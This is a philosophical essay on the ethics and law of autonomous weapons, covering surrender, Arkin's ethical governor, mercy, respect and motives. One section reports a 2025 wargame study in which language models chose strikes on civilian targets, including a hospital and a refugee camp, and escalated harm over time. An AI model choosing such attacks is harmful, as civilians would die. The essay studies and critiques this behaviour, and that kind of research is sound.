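Nobody can know before launch whether a particular soldier will surrender afterwards. Unless the weapon or a person watching detects his surrender, it will not protect him.

Sparrow grants that engineers might teach a machine to recognise a white flag, or that armies might agree to carry electronic "surrender beacons". Injury and damage are harder to recognise. A soldier lying unconscious and alone may look much like one lying in ambush. A ship whose guns are wrecked and whose whole crew is busy keeping it afloat may show the same radar profile as a ship that can still fight. People often recognise such situations because they know how people behave in them. Sparrow limits his own concession by adding that confining the weapon to a restricted area doesn't help much here, because an undersea weapon that never meets a civilian may well meet a crippled warship.

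Wood argues that the law demands less than this suggests. A soldier who wants to surrender has to express it clearly, for example by putting down his weapon and raising his hands. Aircraft waggle their wings and ships lower their flags. The attacker doesn't have to guess at intentions, and Wood says that some existing weapons already recognise such signals. His evidence is two 2015 reports about South Korean sentry guns, which show that the idea is old but not that it works well.

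The law protects wounded people who *should be recognised* as out of the fight, and what an attacker should recognise depends on where he is. An infantryman clearing a trench can hear a man screaming, while the pilot of a fast jet cannot. Wood relies on the "Rendulic rule", which came from a war crimes trial after the Second World War and under which courts judge a commander by the information reasonably available to him at the time. Under this rule, we should not expect a weapon circling high above a battlefield to notice what an infantryman would.

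If duties depend on what an attacker can see, an army could reduce its duties by buying weapons that detect less. Wood tries to prevent this by arguing that a weapon's limitations excuse nobody and instead restrict where people may use it. He also points out that the law forbids fighting in a way that guarantees there will be no survivors. An autonomous weapon must therefore be able to recognise people who are out of the fight, or commanders must use it in a way that spares them by default, such as for single strikes, after which it cannot kill the wounded.

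Tank-search more or less meets this condition, since the munition strikes once and destroys itself. Its victims have no chance to surrender, but neither do the victims of an artillery shell. Person-search does much worse, because over two days a fighter may be wounded, go home or try to surrender. It isn't clear to whom he could surrender. Even if the weapon recognised raised hands perfectly, it could not take him prisoner, and there may be no soldiers within miles who could.

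### Building the rules into the machine

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed building the rules of war into the weapon. His "ethical governor" is software that sits between the program that proposes an attack and the controls that carry it out. Programmers write the laws of war and the mission's orders as constraints, some forbidding attacks and others requiring them. The governor lets the weapon fire only if no constraint forbids the attack and at least one requires it. It then searches the available weapons and release points for a combination that will destroy the target with the least harm to civilians.

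He and two colleagues tested a prototype on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as cultural property. In another, it found a convoy between a hospital and a block of flats, with a taxi nearby. It chose a release point that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. It allowed that risk because a table, filled in beforehand with made-up values, set a tolerable level of civilian harm for each level of military importance.

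The simulation assumed that the drone had already identified everything correctly. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, written around 2010, Arkin lists telling combatants from non-combatants among the "daunting problems" that remained. A human also still judged proportionality, but did so when filling in the table, without having seen the taxi.

Sparrow objects that the attempt to make weapons follow the rules of war on their own rests on an impoverished idea of ethics as a set of clear rules with a clear order of priority. He calls ethics "a realm of meanings". In his view, whether a killing is murder depends on intentions, rights and legitimacy, and why murder is terrible depends on a network of moral and emotional responses that no list of rules captures.

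At the cemetery, a human pilot might have held his fire because the men were burying a friend. The governor blocked the attack because of where they were standing, and it might have let the drone kill them if the funeral had been in an open field. It did not understand the scene, but a machine can follow a rule without understanding it, as a speed limiter does. Judged only by whether the cemetery stays undamaged, the governor did well. Sparrow's objection shows that the governor isn't ethical, but not that it will break the rules.

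Arkin also suggested that a person could monitor the governor's reasoning and step in, and others have proposed that a weapon should call an operator when it meets a case it cannot resolve. Sparrow replies that this gives up the speed and independence from radio links that make autonomy attractive to armies. He adds that if we can't trust a machine to make moral judgements, we can't trust it to detect when its judgements are unreliable. That doesn't necessarily follow, since a junior doctor can know when to call a consultant without knowing what the consultant will say. But calling an operator doesn't prevent the mistakes a machine makes with high confidence, which are probably the most worrying.

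### Language models choosing targets

When Sparrow wrote, almost no known computer system attempted the broader judgements about military advantage and politics. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, now readily attempt them. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had three models play out an air war and recorded what they chose to bomb.

Each simulation had six imaginary countries, all run by the same model, and lasted fourteen turns. On each turn a country could take up to three actions from a menu of thirty, which ranged from diplomacy to air strikes. Of the fifteen possible strikes, five were on military targets and five were on *dual-use* targets, such as bridges and power stations, which serve both soldiers and civilians. The other five were on civilian targets, including a hospital, a refugee camp and a religious gathering. Drinkall ran thirty simulations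 with each model.

| Model | Simulations with at least one strike on a civilian target | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The models also chose more harmful strikes as the crises went on. Drinkall gave each dual-use and civilian target a rough casualty figure based on real attacks, and the average rose from 16.5 per strike in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

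The menu labeled the hospital, and some of the models bombed it anyway, so these results don't measure whether models can recognize a hospital. Arkin's governor would easily have blocked those attacks, because programmers can write a rule like "do not attack hospitals". In that respect, the experiment is a decent argument for hard constraints.

The dual-use strikes are harder for the governor to handle, because whether someone may bomb a power station depends on what it powers and what losing it would do to the enemy. The models were inconsistent about these strikes. Drinkall ran the same crisis three times, changing only the region, yet Gemini-2.5 chose dual-use targets about 1.8 times as often in the Middle East as in the South China Sea. It is hard to see a military reason for this difference.

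The experiment has clear limits. Nobody had adapted these models for military work, their makers have since replaced them with more capable ones, and listing a refugee camp among the possible targets may invite behaviour that a real planning system would not show. With six countries taking up to three actions on each of fourteen turns, a simulation allowed as many as 252 actions, so even the worst model used only a little over 1% of them to attack civilian targets. Every player was a language model, so we can't tell whether human officers would have done better in the same game, which is what Arkin would want to know.

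### Better than which humans?

Arkin claims that machines can obey the rules of war better than soldiers do, not that they will obey them perfectly. A robot doesn't need to shoot first to protect itself, and it feels no fear or anger. It also need not suffer from what psychologists call scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress fit new information to what they already expect. He cites this as a likely factor in the American warship *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

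His evidence about soldiers comes largely from a 2006 survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq by the US Army's Surgeon General. About 10% said they had mistreated non-combatants, by hitting or kicking them or damaging property needlessly, and 17% agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. Fifty-five per cent of the soldiers and 40% of the marines agreed that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person.

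The survey's findings are grim, but they cover attitudes and admitted mistreatment, not how often soldiers unlawfully kill people, and we would need that rate to test Arkin's argument that a machine could do better. Some of the advantages he lists also come from keeping soldiers out of danger, not from removing them from the decision. A remotely piloted robot can hold its fire just as an autonomous one can, because nobody dies if the enemy destroys it. Arkin notes that drone crews have wrongly killed civilians from the safety of a control room, but we should still compare the machine with remote operators as well as with frightened young soldiers on patrol.

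Sparrow rejects the comparison. A soldier who deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot defend himself by pointing out that other soldiers typically kill three. Each soldier could have avoided all such killings, so we can reasonably demand perfection even though soldiers seldom achieve it. Sparrow argues that sending a machine we expect to break the rules is defensible only if the number of dead civilians is all that matters.

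Sparrow is surely right about the soldier, but his example is about deliberate and negligent killing, and a machine's mistakes need not be either. A soldier who takes every reasonable care and still shoots the wrong man has not acted like the soldier in the example. Neither, it seems, has a commander who chooses the available weapon least likely to hit the wrong people, knowing that it will sometimes fail. Commanders who send human troops also know that some will make mistakes and a few will commit crimes, so if expecting some violations were enough to rule out a weapon, it would also rule out sending human troops.

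That doesn't make Arkin's standard the right one. Suppose that in a hundred similar attacks soldiers would wrongly kill thirty civilians, an autonomous weapon would kill twenty, and the same weapon with a person checking its targets would kill twelve. A commander who could have a person check the targets would be wrong to use the weapon without one, even though it does better than soldiers, because he must take all feasible precautions. And if killing even twelve civilians would be excessive for what the attacks achieve, he may not carry them out by any of these methods. An autonomous weapon should therefore be compared with the best feasible alternative, including calling off the attack, and average human performance matters only when average humans are that alternative.

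Some defenders of autonomous weapons appeal instead to what civilians would prefer. Sparrow discusses Brian Williams's argument that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, because the army did much more damage. If the people at risk would choose the machines, it seems high-handed for critics to object on their behalf.

Sparrow answers that this is hardly consent. The attacker in effect tells civilians that he will endanger them with either robots or soldiers. They may have opposed the war, or their country may be the victim of it. They can rationally choose the smaller danger without giving the attacker permission to impose it, just as someone who would rather be robbed without violence hasn't agreed to be robbed. Their preference is still good evidence about which method does less harm, and if an attack is justified anyway, it is a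 reason to use the method they prefer. Sparrow himself says that the argument's real force comes from its consequences, not from consent. The drones in Pakistan also had human pilots, so the preference that Williams reported was not for autonomy.

### Heller and his critics

The lawyer Kevin Jon Heller takes the case against human soldiers further than Arkin did. In a 2023 article that Schwarz and Renic quote at length, he accuses critics of autonomous weapons of idealising people. He says that real soldiers are overconfident and notice what confirms their suspicions, and that training does little to change this. When it comes to obeying the law, he writes, "humans are the problem, not the solution". He also argues that some central requirements of distinction, including recognising surrender, involve little more than recognising objects.

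Schwarz and Renic argue that critics need not think well of soldiers. In their view, the laws of war were written by and for flawed people, on the assumption that whoever applies them understands what it is to kill someone. Even a soldier who behaves terribly may have this understanding, which a machine lacks however well it behaves.

They also accuse Heller of comparing real humans with an imaginary machine. His evidence for good machine vision includes a 94.78% accuracy figure from a company's own material. His evidence that machines can spot guns includes a promotional video for a scanner meant for shopping malls and hotels, with a claimed certainty of nearly 95%. This criticism is hard to answer, because the video was not filmed in a war and, even if both figures were correct, a 5% rate of false alarms would fill a target list with civilians in a town with few fighters.

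But Schwarz and Renic are less cautious about their own forecast that war fought with these weapons will probably be less humane. They call the belief that machines will do better than people "an article of faith", and also say that whether engineers can overcome the technical problems is an open question. If it is open, confidence that machines will do worse needs evidence too. The dispute about accuracy is also separate from the dispute about whether a machine must understand killing. Better test results could prove Heller right about accuracy, but they wouldn't show that a machine understands killing or settle whether it has to, which depends on what the rules require.

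### A good result or a human judgement

One could read the rules of war as demanding only a result. On this reading, a weapon satisfies distinction if it strikes only lawful targets, however that result comes about. Person-search would then be acceptable if it were accurate enough, and the absence of a human would matter only if it led to more mistakes.

The rules don't quite fit this reading. Proportionality depends on what an attacker could reasonably expect, not on the actual death toll, and a loitering munition does not form expectations in the relevant sense. The duty to verify targets likewise falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack".

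Wood, surprisingly, gives the critics their best support here. He insists that the law puts obligations on the people fighting, not on their equipment, so a weapon can neither satisfy nor violate distinction. If so, a machine cannot follow the rules on anyone's behalf, however accurate it is, and a person must have made the judgements they require. Schwarz and Renic would agree, but they differ from Wood over when the person has to make those judgements and how specific they have to be.

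If a judgement about the attack as a whole is enough, Tank-search can comply with the rules of war. At launch, the commander needs good reason to believe that anything resembling a tank in that area during that hour will be a lawful target, and that striking it will not cause excessive harm. He can meet this standard if he knows the area and the civilians have left. The commander in Person-search cannot meet it, because he would need good reason to believe that everyone who matches the profile over two days in a town will still be liable to attack when the weapon finds them, and that harm to people nearby will not make the strike disproportionate.

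A stricter reading would require someone to judge each target shortly before the strike. That rules out Tank-search as well. But it also seems to rule out shelling a trench line after dark, when nobody can tell which soldiers are in it or whether one of them is lying wounded. Most people who accept that any war can be just accept that soldiers may sometimes do this. Someone who favours the stricter reading must therefore either reject much ordinary artillery fire too or find an objection to the machine's choice of target that doesn't apply to this kind of shelling.

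## The human capacity to refrain from killing

Leveringhaus has an objection of this kind. It does not depend on the weapon making mistakes, or even on the machine making decisions. In his article *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2016), he treats an autonomous weapon as something that carries out targeting decisions its programmers have already made. What worries him is that nobody can go back on those decisions at the last moment. He calls this the Argument from Human Agency, and it runs roughly as follows:

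1. A soldier who may kill an enemy, or has orders to, can still decline.
2. Declining out of mercy, pity or doubt can be morally good, even when killing would have been permissible.
3. Once someone has launched a weapon that is off the loop, it will attack whatever target it selects, and nobody can decline.
4. So when such a weapon takes a soldier's place, we lose something of value, even if everyone it kills is liable to attack.

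The conclusion is modest, because an attack can be right even if something of value is lost. It also depends on whether the soldier the weapon replaces could have declined to kill, since otherwise the weapon has not removed that possibility.

Leveringhaus grants that machines have *artificial agency*, meaning that they interact with and change their surroundings. A machine can break off an attack, as the Harpy does when a radar stops transmitting. But it does so only in circumstances its makers planned for, whereas a soldier can decide against an attack for a reason nobody foresaw.

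### The man holding up his trousers

Walzer collected stories of soldiers who could have shot an enemy and didn't. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) retell one from George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War. A man jumped out of the enemy trench, presumably carrying a message, and ran along the top in full view, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell admits he was a poor shot and unlikely to hit a running man at a hundred yards, but he says the trousers were part of the reason he didn't shoot. He had come to Spain to shoot "Fascists", but this man was "visibly a fellow-creature".

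The rules of war did not protect the runner. He was neither wounded nor surrendering, and once he had delivered his message he would presumably be as dangerous as anyone else in the trench. Walzer's other examples include men who were bathing, smoking or enjoying the sun, and their enemies could lawfully have killed them too. So even a weapon that recognised every wound and surrender would have shot all these men.

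Shany and Shereshevsky, who are international lawyers, add that the laws of war permit attacks on combatants but never require them. An army can still order its soldiers to attack and punish those who don't, so a private's freedom to decline may be merely physical. But the law leaves someone in the chain of command free to choose. Shany and Shereshevsky fear that autonomous weapons would attack every lawful target, all the time. That seems exaggerated for munitions that strike once, since commanders still choose how many to launch. The worry is more serious for weapons that could stay over a battlefield for days and attack repeatedly.

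They also disagree with Leveringhaus about what is valuable, which for them is choice itself. A soldier may spare someone out of compassion or on a whim, and either way the people in the battle can believe the outcome is still open.

This seems wrong about whims. If an engineer programmed a weapon to spare one target in twenty at random, the outcome would be open and every target would have some reason to hope, but hardly anyone would think the engineer had restored what we lose when we replace Orwell with a machine. Orwell's restraint mattered because he was responding to something about the man in front of him. Leveringhaus's version, which appeals to pity and mercy, explains this better.

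### How often soldiers hold their fire

Leveringhaus writes that soldiers have often failed to engage the enemy even under orders, but he gives no figures, and reliable ones are very hard to find.

The most famous figures come from S.L.A. Marshall, an American army historian. He claimed in *Men Against Fire* (1947) that on average no more than about 15% of the men in an American infantry company fired at the enemy in a Second World War engagement, and that only about a quarter did in even the best companies. He attributed this partly to the ordinary man's inner resistance to killing. Writers have repeated the figure ever since as proof that most people will not kill if they can avoid it.

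Marshall probably never had the data to support his percentages. The military historian Roger Spiller reported in 1988 that Marshall's surviving notebooks contained no sign of the calculations he would have needed, and that an officer who had attended many of his interviews could not remember him asking who had fired. Marshall may still have been right in the much weaker claim that many soldiers hold their fire, but his percentages are unreliable.

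We could not work out how many soldiers showed mercy even from a reliable figure for how many fired. A rifleman may hold his fire because he is terrified, can't see anyone to shoot at, or doesn't want to give away his position. Walzer's stories do describe mercy, but they come from people who thought the incident worth writing down, and soldiers who did shoot an enemy in his bath were probably less willing to publish an account of it.

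The argument from human agency requires only that soldiers *can* decline to kill, but the number of lives lost by replacing them with machines would depend on how often they do. Machines would kill many people whom soldiers now spare if that rate is one lawful target in ten, but very few if it is one in ten thousand. Nobody can say on present evidence which rate is closer to the truth, and we could infer little about pilots or drone crews from the rate in Orwell's trench.

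### What mercy costs

On Walzer's account, enemy combatants have no moral claim not to be killed, so one might ask why anyone should regret that a machine won't spare them. Leveringhaus answers that rights are not all that matters morally. Killing someone can be permissible without being desirable, especially in war, where people become liable to attack merely by being combatants and often die because of where they happened to be. Similarly, a lender who is entitled to collect a debt from a struggling widow does something good if he forgives it, although she has no right to demand that.

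Leveringhaus accepts that this reply limits his argument, because if nobody is owed mercy, other goods can outweigh it. An objection based on human dignity might forbid trading one person's dignity for a better overall outcome, but his argument contains no such prohibition. If autonomous weapons greatly reduced casualties, it could be right to use them despite losing the possibility of mercy. He insists only that the gain be large and that the weapons' defenders prove it. Shany and Shereshevsky make the same concession.

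Zając (2020), in *No Right To Mercy*, doubts that mercy in war has much value to outweigh. By mercy he means sparing a combatant who is still liable to attack, and he thinks such acts by ordinary soldiers on the just side probably do more harm than good on average. His example is from near the end of the American Civil War, when General Ulysses S. Grant saw Confederate troops escaping across a bridge. Grant chose not to bring up artillery against them, because he had no heart to fire on a mass of beaten men and expected to capture them soon. Over the following week his soldiers had to fight those troops again, in some of the most desperate combat of the war, while Grant worried that they would get away and become guerrillas.

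Grant at least knew the wider military situation and had the authority to put his men at greater risk. A private usually has neither the knowledge nor the authority, and if he spares an enemy, one of his comrades may die as a result. Zając adds that if the war is not worth winning, the soldier should stop fighting altogether.

He allows exceptions, such as the First World War, which he regards as unjust on both sides. It was fought largely by conscripts who faced heavy punishment if they refused. In that war, a habit of sparing men who posed no immediate threat could grow into an unspoken local truce, which saved lives on both sides. This exception matters more than he suggests, because soldiers in an unjust war often cannot leave, and many believe their side is in the right. If an army trained its soldiers not to show mercy because it assumed their war was just, the training would do the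 most damage when that assumption was wrong.

Zając's objection is also much weaker when machines do the fighting. Mercy exposes comrades to danger, but a machine at the front has no life to lose. The spared enemy might still kill a human soldier elsewhere, but the immediate risk is much smaller. A drone pilot can spare someone without risking his own life, though with a weapon off the loop nobody is in a position to show mercy.

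Child soldiers are the hardest case for Zając. He takes an example from Paul Scharre, who served in a small American unit that was watching a centre of Taliban activity. Fighters in the village used a six-year-old child as a spotter. If the soldiers let the child keep reporting their position, they would fail in their mission and might be attacked by a much larger force, but they never treated killing the child as a real option.

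An autonomous weapon without special instructions would treat the child like any other combatant. Zając thinks armies could largely solve this by changing the *rules of engagement*, the orders that set out when a force may attack. They could program the weapon not to fire on very short people, for instance, or to try to capture children instead of killing them. For situations the rules don't cover, he says nearby soldiers should be able to switch off the weapon's fully autonomous mode. That is sensible, but it puts a person back in charge when mercy matters most, which is what Leveringhaus wanted.

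### Bombing from 15,000 feet

Leveringhaus considers a second objection, that his argument comes too late because armies gave up most of the capacity to refrain long ago. During NATO's war over Kosovo in 1999, bomber pilots flew at 15,000 feet. They flew to the coordinates they were given, released their bombs and returned home without seeing the people below, so they could not have noticed a man holding up his trousers.

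Leveringhaus replies that the pilot still had to decide whether to push the button, whereas once someone launches an off-the-loop weapon, nobody has that decision to make. He concedes that an operator on the loop may have almost no real chance to override an attack. In that case, he says, autonomous weapons are less special than they appear, and many established weapons are more troubling than people assume.

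The concession is stronger than the reply. The pilot can refuse to drop the bomb, but he can base that decision only on his general view of the mission. A commander can refuse to launch an autonomous munition on the same grounds. Once the pilot releases the bomb, it takes roughly half a minute to fall from that height, and he usually can't recall it either. In Tank-search, the time between launch and strike may be an hour.

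The capacity to refrain from killing comes in degrees. It depends on what the last person who can stop the attack knows about the people it will kill, and on how much can change after that person's last chance to stop it. A bomber pilot knows little about the people below, but fairly little can change after he releases the bombs. A drone pilot watching live video, even from a thousand miles away, knows more about the people he is targeting, and little can change after he fires.

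This weakens Leveringhaus's claim that autonomous weapons are distinctive, but it doesn't refute the argument. If high-altitude bombing involves the same kind of loss, we have accepted it for decades, perhaps sometimes for good reason and sometimes without thinking about it.

### Rage, revenge and cold killing

Soldiers who can choose to hold their fire can also choose to fire when they shouldn't. Shany and Shereshevsky quote Heller's point that anyone who cites human compassion as a reason to oppose autonomous weapons must also take into account the times soldiers intentionally kill civilians.

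One act of mercy does not make up for one murder. A soldier who spares a lawful target does a good thing that he didn't have to do, whereas a soldier who murders a prisoner violates the prisoner's rights. If mercy and murder were equally common, we would probably do better without either. Shany and Shereshevsky try to avoid this problem by basing their argument on choice instead of emotion, but murder is often a choice too.

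In *Crimes of Dispassion*, which preceded their reply to Heller, Renic and Schwarz argue that this way of counting leaves out a class of atrocities. Some of the worst killing in history was systematic, and the people who carried it out often felt no particular hatred towards their victims. Defenders of autonomous weapons think instead of soldiers who kill in anger.

In the Second Boer War, the British cleared the countryside in drives organised like a sporting shoot, and measured success by a weekly "bag" of people killed, captured and wounded. In Vietnam, the Pentagon under Robert McNamara, a former car executive, judged progress by counting enemy bodies. This rewarded units for killing, and soldiers came to regard almost anyone in peasant dress as a possible enemy. The American drone programme at first targeted confirmed, high-level terrorists, but its standards loosened as killing became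 routine. Barack Obama later said that the machinery had become too easy to use and that he had to impose reforms. Renic and Schwarz also discuss the Nazi camps but deny that autonomous weapons are morally close to genocide.

To explain how ordinary people take part in such things, they use the work of the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who identified three processes that weaken moral restraint:

- *Authorisation* means that people stop judging an act for themselves because someone with authority has approved it.
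- *Routinisation* divides the work into small technical tasks, so that there are fewer moments at which anyone has to ask whether it is right.
- *Dehumanisation* strips the victims of their human standing, and Kelman thought that it also damages the people who do the killing, because they lose their sense of acting on their own values.

Renic and Schwarz expect autonomous weapons to strengthen all three. Operators will defer to a computer whose workings they don't understand. Engineers, programmers and commanders will each handle one part of the process, and none of them will feel responsible for a death. The targets will appear as patterns in data. In their view, removing human anger from war may therefore make cold killing easier.

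The best reply is that people did all the killing in these examples. The soldiers in South Africa and Vietnam could have refrained, and so could the drone crews. Renic and Schwarz cite accounts of how intimate and distressing drone strikes can be for those who carry them out, yet the strikes continued. Their history shows that eliminating rage would not eliminate atrocities, but it also suggests that a person's ability to refrain from firing is weak protection when an institution wants people dead. In Vietnam the trouble came from a quota and an idea of the enemy that was far too broad. Commanders gave both to soldiers, but either could also be given to a machine. A machine with a narrow target category would at least have no career incentive to inflate the body count.

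Renic and Schwarz answer that people often fail to show restraint, whereas machines lack the capacity for it. But people seldom use that capacity in these conditions, so it is worth less than this answer suggests.

The capacity to refrain from killing may be worth more as a check on those who give the orders. A policy of cold killing needs many people to carry it out, and some of them may refuse. Zając, who sees little value in mercy on the battlefield, accepts that weapons which always obey would remove a barrier to unjust wars and could help preserve authoritarian rule. He classes this as a worry about consequences, separate from any wrong to the individual soldier who dies. That seems right, so even someone who judges by outcomes has a reason to care whether people can refuse.

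### Weapons that refuse orders

If obedience is the problem, engineers might build a weapon that sometimes disobeys. Holland Michel's essay *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, published by the Center for War Studies in Denmark, examines this idea. He defines *refusal* as rejecting or departing from an instruction in order to keep to a higher goal. Chatbots already do this when asked how to make mustard gas. A weapon ordered to destroy a target might likewise hold its fire because many civilians are nearby. Arkin's ethical governor was an early design for something similar.

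Such a weapon might well prevent some unlawful attacks. Holland Michel objects that preventing a person from breaking the law is different from enabling him to follow it. If a commander orders an unlawful strike and the weapon blocks it, the civilians survive, but the commander hasn't complied with the law. Holland Michel further argues that a person whose weapon makes these decisions for him loses the agency needed for compliance, so what he does is neither compliance nor violation but "some third thing".

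He is right about the commander whose unlawful order the weapon blocks. A driver whose car won't start because he has been drinking has not decided to stay sober, though other people on the road are just as safe as if he had. But the point doesn't extend easily to a commander who gives only lawful orders. This commander weighs the attack, judges it lawful and means to obey the law, and the refusal mechanism is never triggered. It is hard to see how the mechanism could then take away his agency, except indirectly, if he stopped checking targets properly because he expected the weapon to catch his mistakes.

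Refusing unlawful orders would not restore what Leveringhaus says we lose, which is the human capacity to spare people whom soldiers may lawfully kill. The messenger Orwell chose not to shoot was a lawful target, so a weapon that refused only unlawful attacks would have shot him.

To spare the messenger, the weapon would have to hold its fire where the law allows it to shoot. Shany and Shereshevsky admit that their argument would be weaker if engineers built a weapon that did this, though they see few signs that states plan to try. They also doubt that such a weapon would fully answer their concern about choice, since its restraint would itself be programmed.

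A script can still carry some human restraint. A commander who orders that a weapon must not attack retreating troops is being merciful in advance. His mercy is similar to Grant's, which was also a decision about a mass of men rather than any one of them. Rules of this kind could save more lives than the occasional soft-hearted rifleman, but they can't cover cases that nobody thought of. After reading Orwell, a programmer could add a rule about men holding up their trousers, but that rule probably wouldn't cover the next soldier who deserves pity.

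### Gunner, Artillery and Tank-search

In Gunner, the gunner has an almost complete capacity to refrain from killing. He sees the tank just before he fires, and if its crew have climbed out to wash, he can decide to leave them alone. He might not do so very often, because a crew he spares may soon shoot at him.

In Artillery, the crew cannot see anyone to pity, so they can refuse to fire only on general grounds, such as a belief that the war is wrong. If the observer is watching the enemy position, he can notice that the men there are half-dressed and unarmed and choose not to pass on the coordinates. But if he got the coordinates from radar or from a report several hours old, nobody involved has much more opportunity for mercy than the bomber pilots over Kosovo had.

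In Tank-search, the commander can decline to launch, but at that point there is no particular crew for him to spare. He can show mercy only through the limits he sets, for instance by excluding a road along which he expects beaten troops to retreat. If a crew stopped during the next hour to sit in the sun beside their tank, the munition would still strike it.

How much we lose in Tank-search depends on what the commander would otherwise have done. If he would have shelled the trees based on an old report, he gives up very little by sending the munition. If he could have sent a drone whose pilot watches the tank on a screen until the last few hundred metres, he gives up a real chance that someone will hold back. Even then, the loss is probably smaller than in Person-search, where over two days the weapon will find individual fighters asleep, washing or half-dressed. These fighters are much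 like the men Walzer's soldiers could not bring themselves to shoot.

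## Respect for the enemy and acting for the right reasons

Leveringhaus allows that saving enough lives could justify giving up the possibility of mercy. Other critics hold that letting a machine choose whom to kill is wrong in itself, even if the results are better, usually because it wrongs the person killed.

Philosophers call such objections *deontological*. A deontological theory sometimes forbids the act with the best results. For example, it may forbid a surgeon to kill a healthy patient to save five others with the organs. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins count an objection to autonomous weapons as deontological if it would still hold when the weapons achieved a just aim with the fewest casualties among civilians, enemy soldiers and the attacker's own troops.

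Suppose human crews would have to kill a hundred enemy soldiers to take a ridge, while autonomous munitions would take it by killing sixty. No civilians live nearby. Someone who judges only by outcomes will prefer the munitions. A deontological critic can reply that the sixty would suffer a wrong that the hundred would not. The critic might still choose the munitions, just as someone who thinks it wrong to break promises might break one to save a life. Skerker and colleagues take no position on whether their objection outweighs the lives saved.

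### Respect for the person attacked

During the Vietnam War, the American philosopher Thomas Nagel tried to explain why some ways of fighting are wrong even when they work. He argues in *War and Massacre* (1972) that the moral restrictions on war rest on more than their usefulness. Sparrow quotes Nagel's central principle, that whatever we intentionally do to another person "must be aimed at him as a subject".

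Nagel meant this principle to permit some killing. Hostility towards a person has to respond to something about him that makes it appropriate, and he should be able to recognise himself as its object. A soldier who shoots at a machine-gunner is responding to what the gunner is doing, but if he shot the gunner's daughter to make her father leave his post, he would not be responding to anything about her. The principle also limits what soldiers may do to each other, ruling out weapons meant to maim or disfigure an enemy when stopping him would be enough.

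Sparrow applies the principle to autonomous weapons roughly as follows:

1. An attacker may kill someone in war only if he relates to him as a person and recognises what makes him a legitimate target.
2. When an autonomous weapon selects a target, no person decides that this target should die.
3. The weapon cannot relate to anyone as a person.
4. So nobody stands in the required relation to the people the weapon kills, even if all of them are legitimate targets.

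Sparrow himself raises the main objection, which is that we could regard the weapon as a tool, so that the relation that matters is between the officer who launches it and the people he means to kill. The officer doesn't know who they are, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates a thousand kilometres away. Who will die may not even be settled when an autonomous weapon is launched, but that is also true when a landmine is laid. Sparrow notes that many people are uneasy about landmines too, so the comparison doesn't count entirely in favour of autonomous weapons. Still, if a soldier who lays mines can respect the people they kill, it is hard to see why an officer who launches an autonomous weapon can't respect the people it kills.

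Skerker and colleagues suggest that a machine could come between the officer and his victims only if it were itself a moral agent. But a moral agent could recognise what makes someone a legitimate target, so the respect that Sparrow finds missing could be present.

Sparrow replies that a machine might fall in between, with too little agency to respect anybody but enough to come between the officer's intention and the victim. He points out that people who praise these weapons for making complex decisions by themselves can't easily call them mere tools as well. This is a good objection to how the weapons are promoted, but it doesn't show which description is true, and Sparrow concedes that at least some of the weapons now in development will probably have no agency.

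Sparrow therefore falls back on a second argument, which works even if the weapon is a tool. What counts as respect depends partly on convention. Mutilating a dead soldier causes him no suffering, but it is a war crime because of the contempt it expresses, and different societies may count different acts as mutilation. Surveys show strong public hostility to letting robots kill people, which Sparrow takes as evidence that most people already regard killing by robot as treating the victim like vermin. A crewed helicopter might fire the same Hellfire missile, but he doesn't think this answers the argument. If the officer's tool is the whole autonomous system, then his weapon is that system and not just the missile, and we have to ask what he expresses by using it.

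This version is more modest, and Sparrow admits that it makes the case against autonomous weapons much weaker than critics might like. Leveringhaus warns that disgust is an unreliable guide to ethics. Skerker and colleagues add that other weapons people call evil in themselves, such as poison gas and napalm, are cruel to their victims, whereas an autonomous weapon with an ordinary warhead need not be. The convention could also change. If people got used to these weapons, the insult would fade, and it isn't clear that their victims would still have a complaint. Conventions do give us real reasons, as funeral customs do, but it is hard to believe that this one could justify the deaths of forty more soldiers on the ridge.

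### The right reasons

Just war theorists have long cared about why soldiers kill. Augustine and Aquinas both wrote about the state of the soldier's will, and the doctrine of double effect depends on what an attacker intends. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, base an objection on this concern.

Madock (2024), in *Robot warfare*, retells their two main cases. In the first, a racist fights in a just war of self-defence because he hates the enemy. He obeys the rules of war, but he kills out of hatred. In the second, a sociopath fights in such a war and is simply unmoved by killing people. Purves and colleagues expect us to object to sending either man. Their argument goes roughly like this:

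1. It is wrong to send someone to kill who will do it for bad reasons, even if he obeys the rules of war.
2. It is also wrong to send someone who will kill without any moral reason.
3. A machine cannot act for reasons, because that takes mental states such as beliefs and desires, and probably consciousness.
4. So it is wrong to send a machine to kill, even if it obeys the rules of war.

In the third premise, Purves and colleagues use "reason" to mean a consideration that someone takes to count in favour of killing. The premise can therefore be true even though an engineer can often say why a weapon struck, for instance because the heat it detected matched a stored profile. The engineer's explanation gives only a cause of the strike, as rust might be the cause of a bridge's collapse.

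The first two premises are less secure than they look. Our unease about the racist may come from a suspicion that he will shoot prisoners when nobody is watching. To test the first premise, we have to imagine that he certainly won't. Some unease remains even then, but it may be about his character rather than his actions. A man who pulls a child out of a river for a reward has done the right thing, though we think less of him for his motive. Similarly, a country fighting for its survival might reasonably send the racist to the front if it had nobody else.

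Purves and Jenkins, writing later with Skerker, acknowledged another difficulty. Machines that can't act for the right reasons can't act for the wrong ones either, so if most soldiers kill from evil motives, a concern about motives would be a reason to welcome the machines.

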